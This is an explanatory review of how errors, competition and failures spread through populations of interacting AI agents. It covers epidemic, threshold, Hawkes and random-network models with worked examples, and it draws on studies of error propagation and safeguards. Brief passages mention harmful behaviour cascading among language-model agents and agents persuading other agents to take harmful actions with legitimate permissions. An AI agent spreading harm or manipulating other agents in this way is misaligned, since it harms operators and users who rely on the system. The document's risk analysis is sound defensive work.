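# How failures and competition spread through large populations of interacting AI agents: the models and what they predict

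## What is being modelled, and what kinds of model are used?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Other software turns the model's text into actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, and returns the results to the model for the next step. An agent population consists of many agents, often with different owners, whose actions affect one another because they exchange messages, work on the same files, or trade in the same market. Researchers study these populations with equations and computer simulations that include only the parts of an agent's behaviour that affect other agents. Most of these methods are decades older than large language models.

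### One misread price, three routes

Suppose a chain of hardware shops buys its stock through an AI purchasing agent. A supplier issues a new price list, and the agent reads a price of €10.50 a unit as €1.05. It orders ten times the usual quantity.

Inside the company, a pricing agent uses the false cost to lower the shelf price, a stock-planning agent reserves warehouse space, and a payments agent sets money aside. The error spreads from agent to agent along links. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a similar invented case in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" in a chart as "105K". A procurement agent then places rush orders, a production agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. They argue that an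 agent typically accepts another agent's flawed output as sound, where a person might have queried it.

Small losses at each handoff can also add up to a large one. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite destroyed roughly 6% of what was left, which a check of one step could easily miss. GPT-3.5 is weak by present standards, so the rate is of little use for current agents, but their losses would compound in the same way.

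Fifty other retailers have purchasing agents that have never exchanged a message with the first but run on the same language model. They read the same list and make the same mistake. This is a common shock, an event that affects many agents at once through something they share, such as a model, a data source or a supplier. A population in which most agents depend on one model, or on a few similar ones, is a monoculture. Reid and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from conformity, in which agents talk each other into an error. The distinction matters in practice because cutting the links between agents stops an error that spreads by message, but not one that fifty agents make independently by misreading the same list. Having a second agent check the first doesn't help much either if both run on the same model.

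Another retailer's agent runs on a different model and reads the list correctly, but the surge of orders still empties the supplier's warehouse. The supplier's selling agent raises the price, and the retailer pays more or goes without. The harm reaches this retailer through the market and the limited stock, not through false information. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, calls this indirect interaction, in which agents react to changes in their environment that other agents caused.

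Such trouble can arise even when no agent makes an error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a daily allowance of credits for an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task, so the credits run out before the reset and all the agents stall, including those that used little. The report also describes a hypothetical insurance or energy market in which one seller cuts its price slightly. Shopping agents switch to that seller in large numbers, it raises its price in response, and they all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same.

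In practice, these routes combine. The misreading affects fifty agents through their shared model, spreads inside each company through messages, and reaches the careful buyer through the price. This makes the cause hard to diagnose from a count of failures over time. Fifty failures in one minute look like a very fast contagion, and an analyst who fitted a contagion model to the count would wrongly infer that errors pass easily between agents that were never in contact. Distinguishing a shared cause from contagion requires knowing which agents could have affected which others.

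### Networks, averages and simulations

A network represents agents as nodes and the channels of influence between them as links. A link can be a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and another reads.

Take five agents at the hardware chain. The purchasing agent sends its figures to pricing, stock planning and payments. Pricing affects stock planning, since a lower shelf price means more expected sales. Stock planning instructs a logistics agent, and logistics reports back to purchasing on how much space it has booked. Payments affects nobody. The same network can be written as a matrix, with a 1 wherever the agent in the row can affect the agent in the column:

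| | Purchasing | Stock planning | Pricing | Payments | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stock planning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pricing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent's degree is the number of links it has. The purchasing agent has a degree of four (three outgoing links and one incoming), and the payments agent has a degree of one. An agent with very many links is a hub. A network of five agents is too small to have a hub, but a company whose language model runs thousands of agents can appear in a network as a single node linked to all of them. Hammond and colleagues describe the present concentration on a few base models as a network in which degree is very uneven.

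Multiplying the matrix by itself counts the routes that take two steps. The purchasing row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, because the error can reach stock planning through pricing, and logistics through stock planning. Multiplying by the original matrix again counts three-step routes and gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The 1 in the first column means that the error has returned to the purchasing agent. Logistics has booked extra space because of the false price, and its report looks to the purchasing agent like confirmation that a large order was expected. Modellers often replace the ones with probabilities or strengths, and the same arithmetic then gives the size of a disturbance as it circulates.

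Tracking every agent's exact state soon becomes impossible as the population grows. If each agent can be right or wrong, five agents have 32 possible combined states and a hundred have about 10³⁰. A mean-field approximation avoids this by replacing the exact states of an agent's neighbours with their probabilities or averages. For a hundred agents, the model then tracks a hundred numbers, or just one, the share of agents that are wrong.

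The price of the shortcut shows up even in the small network. Suppose purchasing is wrong on 20% of days, each link passes an error on half the time, and nothing else goes wrong. Leave out the loop through logistics. Pricing, which depends only on purchasing, is then wrong on 10% of days. Stock planning depends on both. Treating its two sources as independent gives

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.145,

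or 14.5% of days. The true figure is 12.5%. When purchasing is wrong, the planner picks up the error directly with probability 0.5 and by way of pricing with probability 0.25, so it goes wrong with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125. That is a tolerable miss. But ask how often purchasing and pricing are wrong on the same day, and the approximation gives 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, against a true 10%. Mean-field methods serve best where each agent has many neighbours that fail more or less independently. Where agents fail together, which is often the very thing at issue, they can be badly off.

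An agent-based simulation runs each agent's decisions separately, step by step, and records the combined result. In most such simulations, the agents follow short rules that the researcher wrote, such as "if the shelf price falls by a fifth, reserve twice the space". These simulations need little computing power, so a researcher can run large populations many times and trace any outcome back to its cause. Their weakness is that the rules are guesses about how agents behave.

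The alternative is to let live language models make the decisions. This avoids having to guess how agents will behave, but it brings other difficulties. Hammond and colleagues judge that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, and suggest training smaller models to stand in for them in a narrow domain. Outputs also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Reid and colleagues, in the 2025 guide, warn that changing an agent's instructions or tools in effect produces a different agent, and advise rewording the instructions to see whether the collective outcome stays the same. A result from live models therefore measures particular models with particular prompts at one date. One compromise is to measure how live agents respond in small groups and write those responses into the rules of a large simulation, although agents may behave differently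 in a large population.

### What a model can be used for

Some models only explain a mechanism. The five-agent network, for example, shows how an agent can receive its own mistake back as apparent confirmation. It would show this with almost any numbers, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

Forecasting a particular system requires much more: measured links, measured rates of error and transmission, and some check against what later happened. Reid and colleagues regard simulation as the main method of testing before deployment, but they acknowledge its limits. Short runs miss behaviour that develops slowly, simplified tools hide the bad choices agents would make among real tools, and a more realistic simulation is harder to calibrate to any one deployment. Simulations can also miss rare disasters. If one run in a thousand ends in collapse, a hundred runs have about a 90% chance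 of showing no collapse.

One proposed remedy for the gap between simulation and deployment is to multiply the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which is larger the less one trusts the simulation. A simulated rate of 2% and a factor of five give a working estimate of 10%. This is sensible for ordinary faults. It is much less convincing for a population near a tipping point, where a small increase in some quantity changes the outcome for everyone, because the simulation may get the kind of outcome wrong as well as its frequency.

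Comparing designs lies somewhere between the two. If a company wants to know whether its agents should pass free text or fill in fixed fields, the simulation only needs to rank the options correctly. Errors that affect both options equally don't change the ranking. The ranking can still be wrong if the model omits something that one design makes worse. A model containing only common shocks will always rank a more varied population higher, but variety can also cause failures. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, against 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The experiment is small and the language models are old, but it shows that a ranking depends on which failures the modeller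 includes.

### Where the methods came from

Epidemiologists supplied the mathematics of contagion, in equations that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. Threshold models, in which a person joins a riot or takes up a new habit only after enough others have done so, came largely from sociology, including Granovetter's work in the 1970s. Engineers studied how the failure of one power line adds load to others, and economists studied how one bank's default ruins its creditors. The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, as Darius and colleagues note. Game theory contributed models of rivals setting prices and drivers crowding onto the same road. In evolutionary game theory, which biologists used to explain conflict between animals, a behaviour's success depends on how common that behaviour already is.

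In 2025, Hammond and 43 colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued for applying these models to AI agents. They objected that developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact. They expected that as software replaced people in existing networks, the networks would gain nodes, because software is easy to copy; interactions would become faster; and connections would become denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anyone. They called for agent-based simulation and evolutionary game theory, and cited power blackouts and stock-market crashes as precedents.

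They also set out the taxonomy that later work has used most. It divides failures into three modes according to the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate where their owners or the public want competition (collusion). Seven risk factors make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, uses the same modes and factors in its entry on multi-agent systems.

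The Gradient Institute's 2025 list covers only agents inside a single organisation. Its six failure modes are cascading errors, failed communication, monoculture collapse, conformity, poor modelling of what other agents know, and conflicting objectives. Darius and colleagues sort 17 risks into seven categories, partly by when in a system's life the risks appear. For example, later decisions can reinforce early mistakes, and agents can drift over time into the same harmful behaviour. Their categories also cover communication, coalitions, shared resources, agents that leave the system, and simple risks that combine into complex ones.

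These schemes help ensure that nothing is forgotten, but they give no rates or sizes, and their headings do not match the routes by which problems spread. Hammond and colleagues, for example, put both errors passed between agents and simultaneous failures of a shared model under "network effects", although the two need different mathematics and different remedies. Darius and colleagues developed a graphical notation for interacting agents, but they acknowledge that it lacks the formal meaning needed for calculation and leave that to future work.

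The Australian government report of August 2026 classifies deployments by how much common authority the agents are under: one organisation that controls them all, several organisations with agreed rules, or an open environment with no one in charge. With each step, there are fewer remedies that a single owner can apply alone. The report also describes actual practice, based on conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026. Most organisations had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose, except in programming, where one agent starts others to share a task. Agents otherwise interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Interaction through markets was more developed, with retailers' automated systems changing prices many times a day in response to competitors. The modelling is therefore somewhat ahead of the systems it describes. Most models of agent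 populations so far explain mechanisms or compare designs rather than make forecasts, because measurements of real populations are lacking.

The main families of model divide the work as follows.

| Family of models | Route | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Links | If one contact can pass on an error, does the error die out or keep spreading? |
| Threshold | Links | If agents change only after several neighbours have, how many must start? |
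| Overload and default cascades | Links that carry work or debts | When one agent stops working or paying, how many others follow? |
| Common shock | Shared model, data or supplier | How many agents fail at the same moment? |
| Market simulation | Market | When does automated selling deepen a fall in prices? |
| Congestion game | Limited resource | How much capacity is wasted when each agent chooses for itself? |
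| Pricing game | Market | Do competing sellers' agents settle above the competitive price? |
| Evolutionary | Market for the agents themselves | Which behaviours become common when users can switch? |

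## When does one agent's error spread to many others?

An error spreads widely when each agent that has it passes it on to more than one other agent, on average, before dropping it. Epidemic models express this condition mathematically, and they apply to a false price that agents repeat in their messages as well as to a disease.

### States, transmission and recovery

In the simplest epidemic model, every agent is either susceptible, meaning it does not have the error yet, or infected, meaning it has the error and can pass it on. In each round, every infected agent infects each susceptible neighbour with a fixed transmission probability. Agents never recover, so in a connected network they all end up infected, and only the time this takes can vary.

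Recovery makes the outcome less certain. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), an infected agent has a fixed chance each round of dropping the error, and then neither spreads it nor catches it again. In the SIS variant, a recovered agent becomes susceptible again. SIS fits an agent that corrects a wrong figure today and reads it again in another agent's report tomorrow.

*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) uses the two-state model and SIR to determine which agents in a simulated society encounter an extreme narrative. The default settings are a transmission probability of 0.45 and a recovery probability of 0.1 per round, both chosen by the researchers. An infected agent stays infectious for ten rounds on average, so it gets several chances at each neighbour. If each round's contact comes before the chance of recovery, the probability that a given link transmits at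 some point is

0.45 / (1 − 0.55 × 0.9) ≈ 0.89.

An agent with three susceptible neighbours would then infect about 2.7 of them.

The independent-cascade model replaces those rounds with a single attempt by each newly infected agent to infect each of its neighbours. Each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, so one contact can be enough to infect an agent. Agents that need several neighbours to persuade them require a different model.

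The branching ratio, b, is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects while almost all agents are still susceptible. With b = 0.8, a hundred independent errors cause 80 more, then 64, then 51, for an eventual total of 500, including the original hundred. With b = 1.5, the hundred cause 150 more, then 225, and the growth stops only when susceptible agents run short. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each one makes the next more likely. The 2024 "Agent Smith" simulation of a million agents was an early demonstration that harmful behaviour can cascade among language-model agents that meet only in random pairs.

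### A growth condition for a particular network

When all agents have similar links, b is easy to work out. For uneven networks, *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for spread from the links themselves. The analysis follows one false claim. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on it, but a reply that mentions the claim to reject it does not count.

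Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i holds the claim in the current round, p the transmission probability and r the recovery probability. In the next round,

sᵢ(next) = (1 − r) sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏ (1 − p sⱼ)],

where the product ∏ runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The term (1 − r) sᵢ covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it. The rest covers an agent that did not hold it and picked it up from at least one sender. This is a mean-field approximation, since it treats the senders as if they went wrong independently.

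Early on, every sᵢ is small. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is then close to 1, and the bracket is close to p times the sum of the senders' probabilities. With two senders, each 2% likely to hold the claim, and p = 0.5, the exact value is 1.99% and the approximation gives 2%. So

sᵢ(next) ≈ (1 − r) sᵢ + p × (sum of the senders' sⱼ).

After several rounds of this, the error usually settles into a fixed pattern across the agents, and the whole pattern grows or shrinks by the same factor each round. The network's contribution to that factor is its spectral radius, ρ, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of links. If every agent reads d others, ρ = d. In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with four other agents, a disturbance leaves the hub, reaches four agents and returns two rounds later four times as large, so ρ = 2. The growth factor is 1 − r + pρ, and the error grows when

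pρ > r.

The hardware chain's five agents have a spectral radius ρ of about 1.22, because an error at the purchasing agent can return through logistics by two routes. With p = 0.5, pρ is 0.61, so the error grows by 11% a round if each agent corrects itself in half of all rounds, and shrinks by 9% a round if each does so in 70%.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also uses the spectral radius to judge stability, and estimates how many further unsupported claims each one generates. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, point out that the threshold changes if agents divide a fixed amount of contact among their neighbours. If each agent reads one randomly chosen neighbour per round instead of all of them, each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so the spectral radius is 1 however many neighbours the agents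 have. Extra links therefore raise the risk only if they lead agents to read more.

### Does the condition work?

Xie and colleagues fitted p and r to small experiments with four communication patterns. Each experiment used five agents, five rounds and 20 trials. They tracked a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact string. The table also lists the spectral radius, which is calculated from the pattern of links.

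| Pattern | Transmission p | Recovery r | Final coverage | Spectral radius ρ | pρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (hub and four others, two-way) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 1.34 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with some reverse links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 1.48 |

The fitted curves differ from the observed ones by only about 3 to 7 percentage points, but a close fit is easier to achieve when, as here, two parameters are adjusted to match four points.

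The estimates of the recovery rate r are weak. An agent that drops an error in 2% of rounds keeps it for 50 rounds on average, so five rounds are too few to measure its recovery rate well. The procedure also biases the estimate downward, because once all five agents had the codeword, the researchers counted them as infected for the remaining rounds. A codeword also contains no error for an agent to correct. When r is at or near zero, the ratio pρ/r is undefined or enormous, so it cannot be used to rank designs. Xie and colleagues recommend checking whether pρ exceeds r instead, but when r = 0, it does so in every network that contains a loop.

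The one-way chain is a plain counterexample. Xie and colleagues call this set-up "layered", and it contains no feedback at all: each agent sends only to the next. A network without loops has a spectral radius of zero, so the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. (The variant with reverse links adds each one with probability 0.3, in a single draw at the start. There is a 24% chance that such a draw adds none, and the chain then has no feedback either.)

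This is because the spectral radius describes what happens to an error that keeps circulating, whereas an error can pass through every agent in a chain once without ever circulating. With a single attempt per link and p = 0.92, an error would reach the fifth agent 72% of the time and infect 85% of the five on average. In a chain of a hundred agents it would infect only 12 or 13 on average, so the prediction of no growth becomes more reasonable as the chain gets longer. The same happens in the hardware chain, where removing the report from logistics to purchasing lowers ρ from 1.22 to 0, but with one attempt per link and p = 0.5, a misread price still misleads 1.9 other agents on average.

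For one-way workflows, a better approach is to add up the error's effect along every path from its source. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same tasks with and without an error and had a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They fitted a response for each agent, multiplied the responses along each path and summed over the paths. The sum ends at the longest path, so it needs no stability condition. A loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds can be unrolled into a longer one-way workflow. Across six workflows and three open-weight models, predicted and measured spread had a rank correlation of about 0.84. The method was better at ranking conditions than at predicting the exact amount of spread.

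Their experiments also suggest that the very high coverage in the codeword trials probably overstates how much damage one agent's mistake does. When a factual error entered at one agent, the accuracy of the final answer fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The codeword trials measure how readily agents repeat something, but an agent answering a question has other evidence and can overrule a bad message. The final answer can also be right even if some agents were misled.

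Xie and colleagues fitted the model to some runs in which a false claim was part of a real task, and it was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Two of the frameworks they tested, CrewAI and LangGraph, used a star of four agents, with ρ = 1.73. In CrewAI, the fitted transmission probability p was 0.22, and the error reached the final product in 42% of runs. In LangGraph, p was 0.47, and the error reached the final product in almost 100% of runs. The condition predicts growth in both cases. CrewAI was far above the threshold, with pρ at 19 times the recovery rate, but more than half of its runs still produced a final product without the error.

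How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In a separate experiment with the same two frameworks, an error that began at the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began at a worker reached 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. In the early-growth pattern, the coordinator of a four-agent star has only 1.7 times the weight of a worker. The larger gap in the experiment suggests that these coordinators pass on much more than they accept. A model with one transmission probability for all links cannot represent this difference.

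### A safeguard that tracks claims

Xie and colleagues also built a safeguard that inspects messages without changing the network. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It returns any claim that contradicts the record to its sender for rewriting. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the safeguard either passes it on with a warning or sends it for a fact check, depending on the setting.

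In tests on three frameworks, the final product was free of the tracked error in 89% of runs at the lightest setting and 94% at the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. In the worst combination of framework and test, the rate was 58%. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each usable, clean result, compared with 21,000 for the lightest and 13,000 for self-review.

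The safeguard had to block rejected claims to be effective. When the researchers kept the detection step but let rejected claims through, only 3% of runs ended clean, compared with 2% with no safeguard, and token use was nearly five times as high. A guardrail that blocked whole messages kept the error out of 79% of final products, but only 11% of runs gave a result that was both clean and usable.

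These trials are another test of the growth condition. In the two set-ups with published fits, the safeguard cut final coverage from about 80% to between 4% and 18%. But pρ exceeded r by 0.07 to 0.15 in every case, so the condition still predicted growth. At a margin of 0.07, an error grows 7% per round and takes about ten rounds to double, which is longer than the run lasts. The safeguard slowed the error enough for a short task, but the fits give no reason to expect that it would contain errors in a population that runs for months. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

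### How large an outbreak gets

The growth condition does not give the final size of an outbreak. For large populations, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, calculates that size using a standard result from random network theory. It assumes that every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked and that an error gets one independent chance to cross each link.

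Take a large population with ten links per agent on average and a transmission probability of 0.15. The branching ratio is b = 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. Suppose a large outbreak eventually affects a share S of all agents. An agent escapes only if none of its links brings the error from an affected neighbour. On average 1.5 of its links would transmit, and a share S of those lead to affected agents, so the expected number of deliveries is bS. In a large random network this number follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of zero is exp(−bS). The affected share therefore solves

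S = 1 − exp(−bS).

For b = 1.5, the solution is S ≈ 0.583, so an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of the population. Substituting this value back in gives 1 − exp(−1.5 × 0.583) ≈ 1 − 0.417 = 0.583.

With a transmission probability of 0.08, b is 0.8 and the only solution is S = 0, so there is no large outbreak. One error affects five agents on average, counting the source, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. The tipping point is at a transmission probability of 0.10. At 0.12, a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents. A small error in measuring the transmission probability can therefore change the forecast from a few failures to thousands.

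Even above the tipping point, a given error may leave most of the population untouched. The chance that a randomly placed source starts a large outbreak is also S, so with b = 1.5 the error fizzles out 42% of the time. Averaged over all sources, the share of agents reached is 0.58², or 34%, but a typical error reaches either almost none of them or about 58%. An operator who has seen three errors die out in a row still has little basis for predicting whether the fourth will spread.

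Real spread is probably more uneven than this. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of language-model agents, 43% of the agents infected early did not infect any others, while the most active fifth caused 62% of onward infections. For a given average number of onward infections, this unevenness makes an outbreak more likely to fizzle. With a mean of 1.5, the chance of fizzling is 42% under a Poisson distribution and 67% under a geometric distribution, which has more zeros and more very large values.

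Nagaraj and Lee checked the equation against simulated networks of 4,000 agents. Above the threshold, the simulated share differed from the equation's prediction by half a percentage point on average. This confirms the mathematics for networks that meet the assumptions, but it isn't evidence about deployed agents. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameter values as illustrative.

The assumptions matter most near the threshold. If every agent had exactly ten links, an agent infected through one of them could spread the error through only the other nine, and b would be 1.35 instead of 1.5. Hubs, which have many more links than average, would raise b. The model also leaves out recovery, so any self-correction has to be included in the transmission probability. It assumes that every link is equally likely to transmit, regardless of the error or the agent receiving it.

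### Dividing the population

If an operator splits the population into four equal segments with no links between them, an error from a single source cannot leave its segment. In the example, it affects at most 58% of that segment, or about 15% of the whole population. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a more contagious case, with b = 2. The largest outbreak fell from 80% of the population with no segments to 20% with four and 5% with sixteen.

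The 15% figure is for a population in which b stays at 1.5 inside each segment because every agent replaces its lost outside links with new ones inside. If the operator cuts the links between segments and agents don't replace them, the average agent keeps only 2.5 of its ten links and b falls to 0.375. No large outbreak is then possible, and an error affects 1.6 agents on average. With fewer links, agents also share less useful information.

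The cap holds only for a single source. With one source in each of the four segments, each segment has an independent 58% chance of a large outbreak. The expected damage is then back to 34% of the population, and there is an 11% chance that all four segments have large outbreaks, which brings the damage back to 58% of the population. With three independent sources per segment, each segment's chance of a large outbreak rises to 93%. An attacker can choose to start in several places, as Nagaraj and Lee note, and a common shock, such as a faulty update to a shared model, can cause errors in several places by accident.

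Segmentation works only if it also cuts every route by which agents affect one another. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical links, such as shared passwords and tools, from the ability of one agent to send another a persuasive request. The receiving agent may carry out the request with its own legitimate permissions, without any technical fault. Suppose the technical links have a branching ratio of 0.8, which is too low to cause a large outbreak on its own, and persuasion adds 0.4. The total is then 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents. If persuasion alone has a branching ratio above 1, dividing the technical network cannot prevent a large outbreak, however many segments there are.

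The two ratios can be added only if an agent affected by one route can pass the problem on by both. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a persuaded agent can pass on only the persuasion, the larger ratio has to exceed 1 for the problem to spread widely, and the population with ratios of 0.8 and 0.4 is safe. They think adding the ratios is usually right in a shared workspace, where the harmful action is often to write something that other agents read. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

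### When each failure raises the rate of further ones

The outbreak equation gives a final total and no timing, and it lets each agent fail only once. Nagaraj and Lee's continuous-time model, a Hawkes process, drops both restrictions. Each agent has a baseline rate of failure. Whenever any agent fails, the rates of the agents it influences jump and then gradually fall back. For agent k,

rate of k at time t = μₖ + Σ Γₖⱼ g(t − t′),

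where the sum runs over all past failures, each by some agent j at some time t′. Here μₖ is the baseline rate, Γₖⱼ is the average number of failures at k that one failure at j directly triggers, and the function g spreads those failures over time.

A hundred similar agents might produce ten failures a day if they did not affect one another. If each failure directly triggers an average of η = 0.5 more, those trigger 0.25, and so on. Each original failure then accounts for an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures, including itself, so the population has 20 a day. The rate rises to 100 a day at η = 0.9 and 200 at η = 0.95, and there is no steady rate when η is 1 or more.

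The function g does not affect these totals. The long-run count is the same whether triggered failures follow within seconds or after a week. But when agents are fast, a person has less time to intervene before most of the damage is done.

When agents differ, the spectral radius of the matrix Γ replaces η, and the failure rate stays finite only if the radius is below 1. A one-way chain has a radius of zero, so failures in it cannot sustain themselves, but their total number still has to be calculated by adding up the paths, as in Yu and colleagues' method. Cutting links between segments can stabilize a population. For example, a uniform population with η = 1.5 is unstable, but if it is split into two isolated halves, each has η = 0.75 and its failure rate settles at four times the baseline.

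A Hawkes process never runs out of susceptible agents, so when each failure triggers more than one other on average, its explosive growth can describe only the early part of a real incident. Failures in this model can also only make further failures more likely, so it can't represent agents that become more careful after seeing another fail, or an operator who switches the system off.

Estimating Γ from real data is hard, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem. Even in their own simulations, measurement was poorest at η = 0.95, where the danger is greatest. The estimated failure rate there varied so much that they left it out of their accuracy figures. They also warn that contagion cannot be distinguished from a common cause using aggregate data, the same difficulty as with the misread price list.

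One large public record of agents interacting shows little sign of runaway spread. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, studied more than 25,000 accounts and about 223,000 comments from the first week of Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. Most comments never received a direct reply. The replies that did come typically arrived within seconds, and threads stayed shallow, as expected with a branching ratio below 1. Eziz uses the idea of self-excitation to interpret the timing but does not claim to have fitted a Hawkes process, and notes that the site's ranking system or the agents' schedules could produce the same pattern. Replies also don't capture all influence, since an agent can read a false claim and act on it elsewhere without replying.

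## Can tests of single agents predict what a population will do?

Tests of single agents can predict what a population will do in the one setting where researchers have checked this closely, provided the test shows an agent exactly what it will see in the population, including how many contacts it has. Such forecasts are rarely possible for human groups because nobody can put the same person in the same situation 200 times, whereas researchers can give a language model the same prompt as often as they like. The theory that turns the model's answers into a forecast began as a theory about crowds, long before language models existed.

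### Thresholds

Epidemic models treat each contact as a separate chance of infection, whereas in a threshold model an agent does something once a certain number or share of others have done it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and joins after seeing one rioter, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the next person joins, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by a second person with threshold 2, only the first person riots, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining.

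If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other, so a survey of averages would have missed the difference completely. A forecast needs the whole distribution.

This fragility comes partly from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lets people act slightly at random, with a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches their threshold. It also lets rioters drop out again. At one of the paper's settings, a person with a threshold of 2% joins with probability 0.45 when only 1% of the crowd is rioting, so a single gap in the thresholds no longer stops the riot. With these changes, the group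 became easier to predict even though individuals became harder to predict. Language models usually answer with some randomness too, and this need not prevent a forecast of how a population of them will behave.

### Why more links can stop a cascade

Granovetter's rioters can all see the whole crowd. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead gives each agent a limited set of neighbours, and the agent acts once at least a fraction φ of them have acted. Watts chose a fraction, reasoning that each signal counts for less when a decision maker receives more of them.

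Suppose one agent in a large, sparse network becomes active. Each of its neighbours then has one active neighbour, and an agent with k links becomes active in response only if 1/k is at least the threshold φ. If φ is 0.18, agents with up to five links become active (1/5 = 0.20) and those with six or more do not (1/6 ≈ 0.17).

Whether the cascade grows depends on what lies at the far end of a link. Let pₖ be the share of agents with k links and z the average number of links. Following a random link leads to an agent with k links with probability k pₖ/z, because agents with more links sit at the end of more of them. If that agent gives in, it has k − 1 other links along which to pass the change on. The branching ratio is therefore

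b = Σ (k pₖ / z) × (k − 1), summed over k ≤ 1/φ,

and a single agent can start a very large cascade only if b exceeds 1. This is Watts's cascade condition.

In a random network where every pair of agents is equally likely to share a link, pₖ follows a Poisson distribution with mean z. Then k(k − 1)pₖ = z² pₖ₋₂, and with a limit of five links the sum reduces to

b = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3).

| Average links z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
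|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio b | 0.98 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

The condition holds for z between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below that range, the network is too fragmented to carry a cascade. Above it, most agents have so many neighbours that a single one makes no difference. Adding links therefore eventually stops cascades, whereas in an epidemic model with a fixed chance of transmission per link, it can only help the infection spread.

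Near the upper limit, a dense network can look stable but still have a rare cascade that reaches almost every agent. Once such a cascade is under way, agents that would have resisted one active neighbour have several, and nearly all become active. Watts simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours each (z = 6.14), just past the calculated limit, which is not sharp in a finite network. One trial in 1,000 produced a cascade, and it spread through the entire system. The other 999 trials would have looked like evidence of stability. Large cascades were possible over a wider range of conditions when thresholds varied, because some well-connected agents then had low thresholds.

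Watts's condition also assumes a single starting point. Real adoption often proceeds differently, as *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) points out: new people keep adopting on their own account, which theorists have represented by starting the model with many adopters. Gleeson and Cahalane (2007), in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*, worked out the average final size of the cascade for any starting share. Let ρ₀ be the share of agents active at the start, and q the probability that a random link leads to an active agent. Then

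q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) Σ (k pₖ / z) A(k, q).

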